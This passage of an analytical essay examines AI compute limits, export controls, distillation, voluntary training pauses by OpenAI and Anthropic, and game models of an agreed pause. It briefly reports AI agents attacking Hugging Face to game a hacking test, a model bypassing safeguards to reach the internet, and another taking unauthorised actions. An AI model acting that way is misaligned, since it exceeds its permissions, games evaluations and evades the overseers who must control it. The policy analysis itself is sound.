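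Part of that gain came from reasoning training, which V3 largely lacked, so a fairer starting point is the May 2025 version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. From R1 to Kimi K2.5, the score rose 6 points in eight months, or about 9 points a year, while training compute rose by less than half. Anthropic's models gained about 14 points a year between February 2025 and February 2026, so the rate from R1 to Kimi K2.5 was about 65% of Anthropic's. At the illustrative growth rates used earlier, a developer whose compute grew this slowly would progress at about 60% of the trend rate. The agreement may be a coincidence, because each score is uncertain by several points and the comparison uses models from different companies.

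One way Chinese developers kept improving was by using chips they had obtained before the rules tightened. DeepSeek's technical report says the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to satisfy the 2022 controls and that the 2023 rule then banned. A developer can continue at its current scale for some years with a stockpile like this, but the stockpile doesn't grow.

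DeepSeek and others also made training more efficient. A shortage of compute gives researchers a strong reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a company with a huge training run would lose more if such an idea failed. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that this lets developers with little compute discover methods faster overall. Testing ideas takes compute, and the richest companies can also pay for the best researchers. OpenAI and Google introduced many of the most important methods.

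Copying such methods is easier than discovering them. Within months of OpenAI releasing its first reasoning model, o1, several other laboratories had built reasoning models of their own. DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the training compute that Epoch AI guesses for o1. But a developer that copies still has to work out which methods matter and run its own training. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't remove the need for research.

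Distillation probably helped more. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, quotes a former Alibaba engineer on its appeal. A developer pays for one difficult answer from an American model and can then reuse it to train its own model. In 2024, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve an Alibaba model.

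Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed to approach a leading model's broad abilities several-fold, but less than tenfold. For comparison, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The savings from distillation vary greatly from test to test. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%, but only 62% on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72%. The smallest model scored 34% on the science questions.

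American companies can also restrict distillation. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges connected to suspected distillation campaigns. According to The Business Times, Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta as those from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to use. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design.

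### When chips come back

The Chinese case offers little evidence about how quickly developers advance once they regain compute. The controls have mostly tightened since 2022, so there are few clear cases of a developer suddenly regaining access to chips. In July 2025, the US government said it would again allow sales of the H20, a slower Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, after blocking them for three months. Within weeks, the Chinese government was warning companies not to buy it. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. A useful test would require data on when one company received its chips, how many it received, and how fast its models improved before and after.

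Chinese chips could also end the shortage, but not immediately. DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that Chinese hardware is catching up in its specifications, but its software is unstable and poorly documented. A developer that switches to these chips therefore needs time to adapt its training methods as well as to install the hardware. Moonshot could face the same problem, since it plans to ask Chinese chip makers about using their processors.

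xAI offers a partial substitute for the missing case. No government had cut it off from chips, but it started late and then built its Colossus data centre within months. Although its Grok 4 probably used several times as much training compute as GPT-5, Epoch AI gives it 147 points, the same as OpenAI's o3 from three months earlier and three fewer than GPT-5. The extra chips helped xAI catch up with the leaders but did not carry it past them. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, so a more experienced developer might have gained more from the same hardware.

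DeepSeek made one of the fastest advances by a constrained developer without a large increase in training compute. Between V3 and the May 2025 version of R1, its score rose 9 points in five months, about one and a half times Anthropic's later pace. The main change was reasoning training, a method OpenAI had already shown to work. This fits the earlier argument that a developer can adopt a known technique faster than it can build new data centres.

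The growth formula gives a rough idea of what ending the controls might do. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of the leaders' compute and closes this gap in six months. At the illustrative rates, it would grow at 2.7 times the trend rate. But if distillation already cuts the compute it needs by a factor of three, its effective gap is only a factor of 3.3, and it would grow at 1.9 times the trend rate. Its own compute would still increase just as much, but it would lose the benefit of distillation as it caught up, because it would run out of stronger models to learn from. An effective gap of 3.3 equals a little over five months of trend growth, which is within the range of the measured lags.

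Six months would be too short if the developer had to build data centres. The developer could recover faster if the US government stopped restricting rentals, because the chips would already be running in Malaysia or elsewhere. This assumes other customers have not taken the capacity.

### Why capping leaders is different

Chinese developers' progress under export controls probably overstates how much leading developers could achieve under a similar cap. Leaders have no stronger model to learn from, and no rival has already shown them which methods work. They would still find better algorithms, but would have to make the expensive failed attempts themselves. Followers' lag of four to seven months therefore doesn't mean a cap would delay leaders by only that much.

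If the cap covered all the leaders, it would eventually slow the followers too. The followers could still catch up to the capped level by learning from the leaders' existing models, but to go further they would have to discover new methods themselves. A cap on the followers alone would not slow the leaders, and it may become more effective over time. Epoch AI expects companies with the most compute to run more AI systems to speed up their research, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

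A follower that suddenly regains chips will probably reach a level that the leaders have already passed. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as time for people who defend computer networks to prepare. These defenders have less protection once an open model reaches the same level, because its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. If a leader jumps instead, nobody will have had this time to prepare.

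Unlike the proposed rules on how companies divide their compute, export controls also leave the developer without the chips. A Chinese company must therefore buy or rent them before it can catch up, while an American company under the proposed rules would already own them.

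## Observation: pauses that AI developers imposed on themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their training in 2026, mostly after their AI systems had taken unauthorised actions. These pauses lasted weeks, while many of the caps discussed so far would last years. No outsider could enforce the pauses, and leading American developers already have the chips to train their next models, so a developer that pauses can resume as soon as it likes.

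### A promise that depends on being ahead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company needs before it develops or releases more dangerous models. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to delay models that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, from February 2026, made the promise depend on competition. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes the new condition, under which Anthropic will delay such models "unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Voluntary pauses did not end with this change, although Transformer's newsletter issue about it was titled *The end of voluntary pauses*.

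The new condition limits how long Anthropic would pause alone. Its lead shrinks by a month for every month it pauses while its rivals continue, so with a three-month lead, its policy would allow it to resume in less than three months. If it were level with its rivals, it would have no duty to pause. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race, when a developer has the most reason to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant.

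In November, chief executive Dario Amodei made a broader promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This promise does not depend on rivals, but it would apply only if the company gave up its founding belief. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he holds this belief or how he would find out that it was wrong.

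### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a test of hacking skills. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced his company to pause training.

On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results, for two weeks on models it intended to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. The company said it had wanted time to meet its standards for developing and testing models internally. OpenAI set those standards itself and decided when it had met them.

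Less than a month later, OpenAI paused again. Business Standard reports that an internal model had bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. This time the company stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models and promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say this pause came at "a real competitive cost". They write about it in the past tense, which suggests it is over, but they give no restart date and describe no test that the new safeguards had to pass.

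### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's first pause also followed security incidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that became public in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's post of 31 August described the pause more narrowly, as a halt to the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks.

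Amodei then called for slower progress across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks researchers can learn a lot about them from current models. He also fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

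On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions) had not improved enough by January. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic had moved dozens of people from its training teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over a hundred more. It had also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. The company is holding back general release of some frontier models until it can detect misuse more reliably, while smaller-scale research continues.

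The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capability before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment and security work with the model can start as soon as the company approves it for internal use.

The table compares OpenAI's pauses with the measures Anthropic announced in November. In every case, the company itself decides whether it has met its conditions.

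| Pause | What stopped | What could continue | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Other training, except the largest planned run | OpenAI's own security standards |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The largest planned training run | Smaller runs | The same standards |
| OpenAI, from September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Work on less capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards |
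| Anthropic, November to January or later | Pretraining of the next frontier model | Smaller research, safety work, sales of existing models | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment |
| Anthropic, after each new frontier model | Use of the model in capability research | Safety work, and capability research with older models | 14 days have passed |

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Some indirect evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" to protect the next model against theft, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

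Amodei proposes to address the problem of verification by embedding independent evaluators in each company, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who could in principle confirm that a training run has not started. But thezvi reports that the companies have not granted full employee-like access, partly to protect their trade secrets.

### How much ground a short pause loses

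These pauses confirm that a developer with chips at hand can restart almost immediately, as argued in the earlier analysis of recovery time. OpenAI began its largest run ten days after telling the public that it was on hold. Because the pauses were so short, they provide much less evidence about whether a developer then catches up.

At the illustrative growth rate of fifteenfold a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.11 in two weeks and 1.37 in six. Anthropic's models recently gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index, or about half a point in two weeks and 1.6 points in six. The uncertainty in a single model's score is larger than either gain, so even if OpenAI had made up its two lost weeks within the next two weeks, the catch-up would not have been detectable on the index.

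The scores contain no obvious surge. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run, and Epoch AI gave the model 167 points, 17 more than GPT-5 had scored thirteen months earlier. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the usual pace. But OpenAI must have done most of Astra's training before the summer pause. The model from the run that began on 28 August would be a better test, although the September pause probably interrupted that run too.

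METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. A rebound from the summer pause is a weaker explanation, since regaining even four lost weeks would add only about 8% to a year's progress. If METR is right, Anthropic now loses about as much progress on such tasks from a six-week delay as it would have lost from a twelve-week delay a year ago.

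By a rough calculation, Anthropic might regain a little under 60% of the November delay. Suppose that pretraining takes three months, using the chips and methods available on the day it starts. At the illustrative rates given earlier, waiting six weeks would provide 20% more computing power and methods that are 14% more efficient. Anthropic could then train the same model in about 67 days instead of 91, and would finish two and a half weeks late instead of six.

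The true share is probably lower. Anthropic could have added new chips to a run already under way, so waiting for them saves less time than the calculation assumes. Anthropic has also moved researchers away from capability work, and they can't resume their old projects as quickly as chips can be assigned new work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei says in the notes to his essay that the continuing smaller-scale research will make up for part of the delay but by no means all of it.

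### Reasons to resume early

Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Withholding a finished model gives rivals time to release a comparable one. Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

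Google did not slow down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and claims that the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. A company that pauses while a rival reports such signs has to worry that self-improvement will widen the rival's lead.

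In a related complaint, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI write that they increasingly make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company that can't see what its rivals are doing may end a pause early because it assumes the worst about them.

Investors may put less pressure on developers to avoid pauses than one might expect. Anthropic went public on 19 November, after raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. It warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Yet its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because a major index was adding it, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. It does suggest that they didn't see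 a six-week delay as a serious loss.

AI developers may react differently to a longer pause. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, and it can keep selling them while its next model is delayed. A training delay reduces revenue only months later, when the next model comes out late and customers compare it with what rivals already offer. The financial pressure to resume therefore grows as a pause continues.

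If all the leading companies paused together, none would fall behind the others. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in June, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, had already identified antitrust law as a major obstacle. It sets out four ways to make developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities:

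- Developers pause voluntarily under public pressure.
- They agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- They hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- The law requires them to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

Public pressure and legislation should raise the fewest antitrust problems because they don't require competitors to make a deal, but public pressure leaves every company free to end its pause. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he suggested limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety. In his November essay, he turned to legislation.

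### Waiting periods

Amodei wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, so that people have time to study it first. He compares the rule to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor from running out of control. A government agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

How much a waiting period slows research depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose researchers work m times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of W days, they continue at the old speed, so they fall behind by W(1 − 1/m) days. If the new model makes them one and a half times as fast, a 14-day wait sets them back less than five days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days sets them back 20 to 30. If it makes them four times as fast, the delays are about 10 days and 45 to 68 days. The rule therefore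 slows a company more as AI takes over more of the research, as Amodei's comparison with control rods implies.

In the extreme case, each model does all the work of building its successor. A 90-day wait would then allow at most four generations a year, however fast the models worked, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. A company could partly avoid this limit by letting an older model start on the next generation during the wait.

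The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once recursive self-improvement takes off, reaching the level that worries him would take six more generations of Claude models.

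On that assumption, six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks. Amodei wrote in September that an additional year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, and 12 weeks is far less than that. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the legal proposal, could add 12 to 18 months and so provide the time he asked for, but only if AI systems were doing nearly all the research. If a new model made researchers one and a half times as fast, six such waits would delay progress by only four to six months.

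Short waiting periods create little overhang. When one ends, the company gains the use of one new model, so capability rises only by the difference between that model and the previous one. If an agency extended the wait by a year, the company might have several newer models in reserve by the end. The agency could limit the resulting jump by approving them one at a time.

Tech Trenches identifies another weakness in Anthropic's voluntary version. The company itself decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research, and much work could count as either. For example, research on making a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better research assistant.

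### Capability thresholds instead of compute limits

The November essay also considers how a law could slow the development of the most capable models more generally. One option is to limit the computing power that companies devote to improving capabilities. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability, which a government agency would set. If a model reached a threshold before the company's safeguards had improved to match, the law would stop the company from training it further or deploying it.

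This preference follows from the fact that compute limits weaken over time. In June, Anthropic proposed regulation for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company wanted to switch to capability thresholds eventually, because it expects dangerous models to require less compute over time. A capability threshold doesn't loosen when methods improve. It also fits the AI Futures Project's definition of pacing, which is to moderate when developers build AI systems above a specified level of capability.

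Developers can count the operations in a training run beforehand, but they can measure capability reliably only once a model exists. A company with a large stock of unused chips could therefore train a model that passes the threshold by a wide margin before anyone tests it. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require tests during training or limit how much larger each run may be than the last. Amodei's proposal that companies assess risks before each training run would help only if they can predict what the run will produce.

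Altman and Brockman proposed a similar plan in an essay published a few hours after Amodei's. They want limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, and would raise these limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. The test for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

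OpenAI proposes to measure capability mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Lower values are better. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation to a model's IQ, and OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures over time.

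OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore not have captured much of what OpenAI's o1 gained from reasoning training. It would work much like a cap on pretraining, and developers would move their effort to the later stages of training.

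Diario TI adds that OpenAI does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei welcomes the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure, but he wants public agencies or licensed auditors to do the testing and to have the power to block a model.

Three years earlier, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI raised the possibility that developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capabilities to a certain rate per year. Such a rule would address sudden jumps more directly than thresholds do, because it would also apply to a developer catching up after a pause. Under thresholds, a developer that has stored up chips and methods can advance as fast as it likes until it reaches the next one. The largest permitted jump is then the distance between two thresholds, so a regulator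 who fears jumps should set them close together.

### Objections to the November proposals

Some critics want governments to go much further. Representative Greg Casar says he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A permanent ban would have no planned end when capability could rebound, but capability could still jump if developers evaded the ban or lawmakers repealed it.

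Other critics distrust the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expects rules that only companies with many lawyers can follow to protect those companies from new competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic since 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that suits it, and has mocked Amodei's plans as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts that Anthropic fits the usual pattern of industries gaining control of their regulators, which normally happens slowly and out of public view, because the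 debate over AI is loud and the public is wary of the industry.

The accusation of self-interest has some basis, because Anthropic could meet the proposed rules more easily than a newcomer could. But the rules would also delay Anthropic's use of its best models by 60 to 90 days each time, and a company that is ahead in automating its research would lose the most from such delays.

A more practical worry is that companies would satisfy the rules only on paper. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game, and sees little in Amodei's testing and auditing proposals that would force a company to change its plans.

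Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. thezvi asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The first reason would not count against such a pause if the parties could trust each other to keep to it.

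## Game models: how long an agreed pause can hold

Rivals that don't trust each other can still keep to a joint pause if each would have time to respond when the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates this time by extending Gan's model of a paused company to two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree to stop improving AI capabilities for 36 months, while safety research and chip purchases continue. The main result is that the time to respond shrinks as the pause goes on, even if both countries comply and the gap between them stays the same.

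### How a follower catches up

In the model, the follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows and the follower has less left to copy.

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. The follower starts out at speed a + δG₀ and slows down as the gap closes. If a stays constant, it catches up after

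T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. The raw lead, G₀/(a + δG₀), is the time the follower would need to catch up if it kept its starting speed.

With u = 3.9 and δ = 13.2% a month, the raw lead is six months but catching up takes twelve. The follower closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the rest. By the end, it moves at a fifth of its starting speed because it has almost nothing left to copy. A leader that halts therefore stays ahead for longer than its raw lead, and the more its rival depends on copying, the longer the leader stays ahead.

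Nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from diffusion. Gan takes two judgments from the AI Futures Project, a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year, and calculates the share that would make them consistent, which ranges from 58% for an eight-month lead to 94% for a four-month lead. In the full model, where a developer's own research speeds up as compute and capability grow, 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion at the start.

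The leader could then match the follower's own research with just 1.7% of its compute. That figure looks low for China if its best developers have about a tenth of the leaders' compute. A follower with stronger research of its own would catch up sooner.

### Why the response window shrinks

If the follower cheats, the leader has to restart before the follower catches up, so the follower's catch-up time determines how long the leader has to respond. Iran's breakout time played a similar role in the 2015 nuclear agreement, except that the negotiators capped the equipment itself.

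Under Gan's pause, both countries keep installing chips as fast as the paused company in the earlier model. A secret programme launched after a year therefore has four times the compute of one launched on the first day, and can do its own research twice as fast. Doubling a halves u, which in the simple formula cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2. The full model gives a catch-up time of 8.61 months for a programme launched after one year and 5.74 months for one launched after two.

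An agreement with a fixed detection standard can therefore become unsafe even if its terms stay the same. On the first day of a pause, finding any violation within a year is just fast enough to catch a follower before it overtakes the leader. But if a follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors catch it ten months later, it has already overtaken the leader, even though they met the standard.

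In the model, a compliant follower is frozen, so it also stops adopting methods that would make its AI systems more capable. That would be hard to check, because engineers could keep studying the leader's published methods without training anything. A later secret programme would benefit from what they had learned, so the real window might shrink faster than the model predicts.

### When both countries would keep the pause

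Having time to respond isn't enough to hold an agreement together. Each country must also prefer complying to cheating, and prefer paying for inspections to having no agreement. Gan represents these choices with a small game in which both countries have the same payoffs:

- If both pause, each gets 2.5.
- If one advances in secret and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the country that waited gets 0.6.
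- If both race, each gets 1.0.

Under the model's assumptions, each country values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at 4. It expects half of that control, worth 2, unless one side breaks out. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. The expected payoff from a race, in which both advance, is therefore 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 for each country.

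The threat to restart is credible only if a country that discovers cheating is willing to do it. In this model it is, because the payoff is 1.0 for racing and only 0.6 for waiting.

Inspections then have to make cheating unattractive. A cheater gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and restarts. A side that complies gets 2.5, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery within the window reaches about 32%. For a 12-month window, monitoring must be able to detect a secret programme at a rate of 0.032 per month. The required rate is 0.383 divided by the window in months, so a shorter window requires a proportionally higher rate.

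Inspections must also take away no more than each country gains from the agreement. Each gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and in the example a monitoring rate of m reduces its payoff by 27m. Neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. That rate deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs (race = 1.0) |
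|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, this point comes earlier, at month 10.9.

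Halving the cost of monitoring reduces the critical window to 3.45 months and keeps cooperation possible through month 31.8. The game stops applying at that point, but the agreement doesn't break down, because with little more than four months of the pause left, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.8 months, which is longer than the follower's catch-up time even on the first day, so no agreement is possible.

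The countries can also make cooperation more valuable by committing to the same amount of safety research and verifying it. This makes the pause safer, and in the example the pause holds through month 25.5 instead of 18.9.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan says explicitly that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. How long the agreement lasts is very sensitive to these values. If the leader expects 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8.

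The payoffs are also based on milder dangers than the rest of the model. A higher risk of catastrophe makes a pause more valuable but weakens the threat to restart that enforces it. In Gan's main scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join in, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat works only after six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk from a race is only 28%, cooperation is worth too little and the agreement fails almost immediately.

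In this model, monitoring can deter cheating even when cheating would probably succeed. At the threshold, a secret breakout succeeds 68% of the time, and inspectors would take 31 months on average to find one. A government that overrated its chances, or valued control more than the example assumes, might well try. Reducing the success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, over three times what either country would pay for. Even if both countries paid the most they were willing to, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time.

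It is also unclear what the follower would win by cheating. If it cheats from the first day while the leader waits out all 36 months, it overtakes the leader's frozen models. But it then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone, AI that surpasses top human experts, first. A breakout in this calibration is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to cripple the leader's data centres. If winning means reaching the milestone first, the follower gains nothing by cheating, and the date of month 18.9 is no longer meaningful.

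A pause is harder to sustain when rivals are closer. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so an agreement never starts at the baseline monitoring cost, though it could at half that cost. Countries with equally capable AI have no gap to close, so Gan instead asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If it takes only six months, the agreement never begins.

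The leader can cheat too. The main example fixes the follower's time to respond at 12 months, even though the leader's chips also accumulate. Letting that time shrink can also bring the date forward to month 12.4.

The game also doesn't determine whether the countries would cooperate, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when the conditions hold. Neither country wants to be the only one that pauses. The finding that the time to respond shrinks during a pause is more reliable than any of the specific dates. Two years of compliance shorten that time in every variant that starts with some.

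### Freezing the chip stock

The catch-up time shrinks during the pause only because research capacity grows. If the follower's chip stock stopped growing on the first day, the catch-up time would be the same whenever it cheated. Gan doesn't report this case, but the paper's equations and parameters give about 15 months. This is longer than the original 12 because the follower would also gain no chips while catching up. The catch-up time would stay well above 6.89 months for as long as the freeze lasted.

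A late freeze helps less because it preserves only what is left of the window. Stopping chip growth one year into the pause would hold the window at a little over 10 months. Stopping it after two years would hold the window at about 6.6 months, already below the critical length.

Slowing growth has an intermediate effect. Under the same equations, the window would stay above the critical length for the full 36 months if compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six. Gan finds that the agreement would last only until month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months.

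Freezing the stock of chips also reduces the jump at the end of the pause. In the main example, the leader restarts with 64 times as much compute as it had at the beginning and makes progress in 3.6 months that would have taken 18 months at full speed. If the stock stayed fixed during the pause and grew again only afterwards, the same progress would take the usual 18 months.

These benefits also depend on algorithms not improving. If chips are frozen but better algorithms make each chip three times as productive in research every year, the illustrative rate used earlier, research capacity still grows almost as fast as before. The last month of cooperation then moves only from month 18.9 to about month 25. Freezing chips therefore works much better when research into algorithms is also restricted.

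Under a freeze, countries would give up the income and services that new chips could provide. This loss reduces their gain from cooperating, and so the amount they are willing to pay for inspections. If the follower still had 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader, the agreement would fail from the start if the loss exceeded about a quarter of each country's gain from cooperating. The limit would be about a sixth if a country could avoid the loss by cheating.

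### What the draft agreements say about leaving

Gan's game is about secret cheating, but countries can also leave an agreement openly. Two recent proposals for capping training compute set out how they could do so.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) is the stricter proposal, a full draft treaty. It would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Developers could use up to 10^23 FLOP to refine models that existed before the agreement. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve runs above 10^22 FLOP in writing.

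The draft also requires countries to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility within 120 days. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so anyone training in secret on permitted hardware would make slow progress. Inspectors would monitor how the declared chips are used, and new methods would be banned unless an international technical body had listed them as permitted.

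Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar cap among the NATO countries and China but looks mainly at how the cap should end. Finke deliberately assumes that enforcement is weak, so no country can shut down another's chips and countries comply mostly to protect their reputations.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
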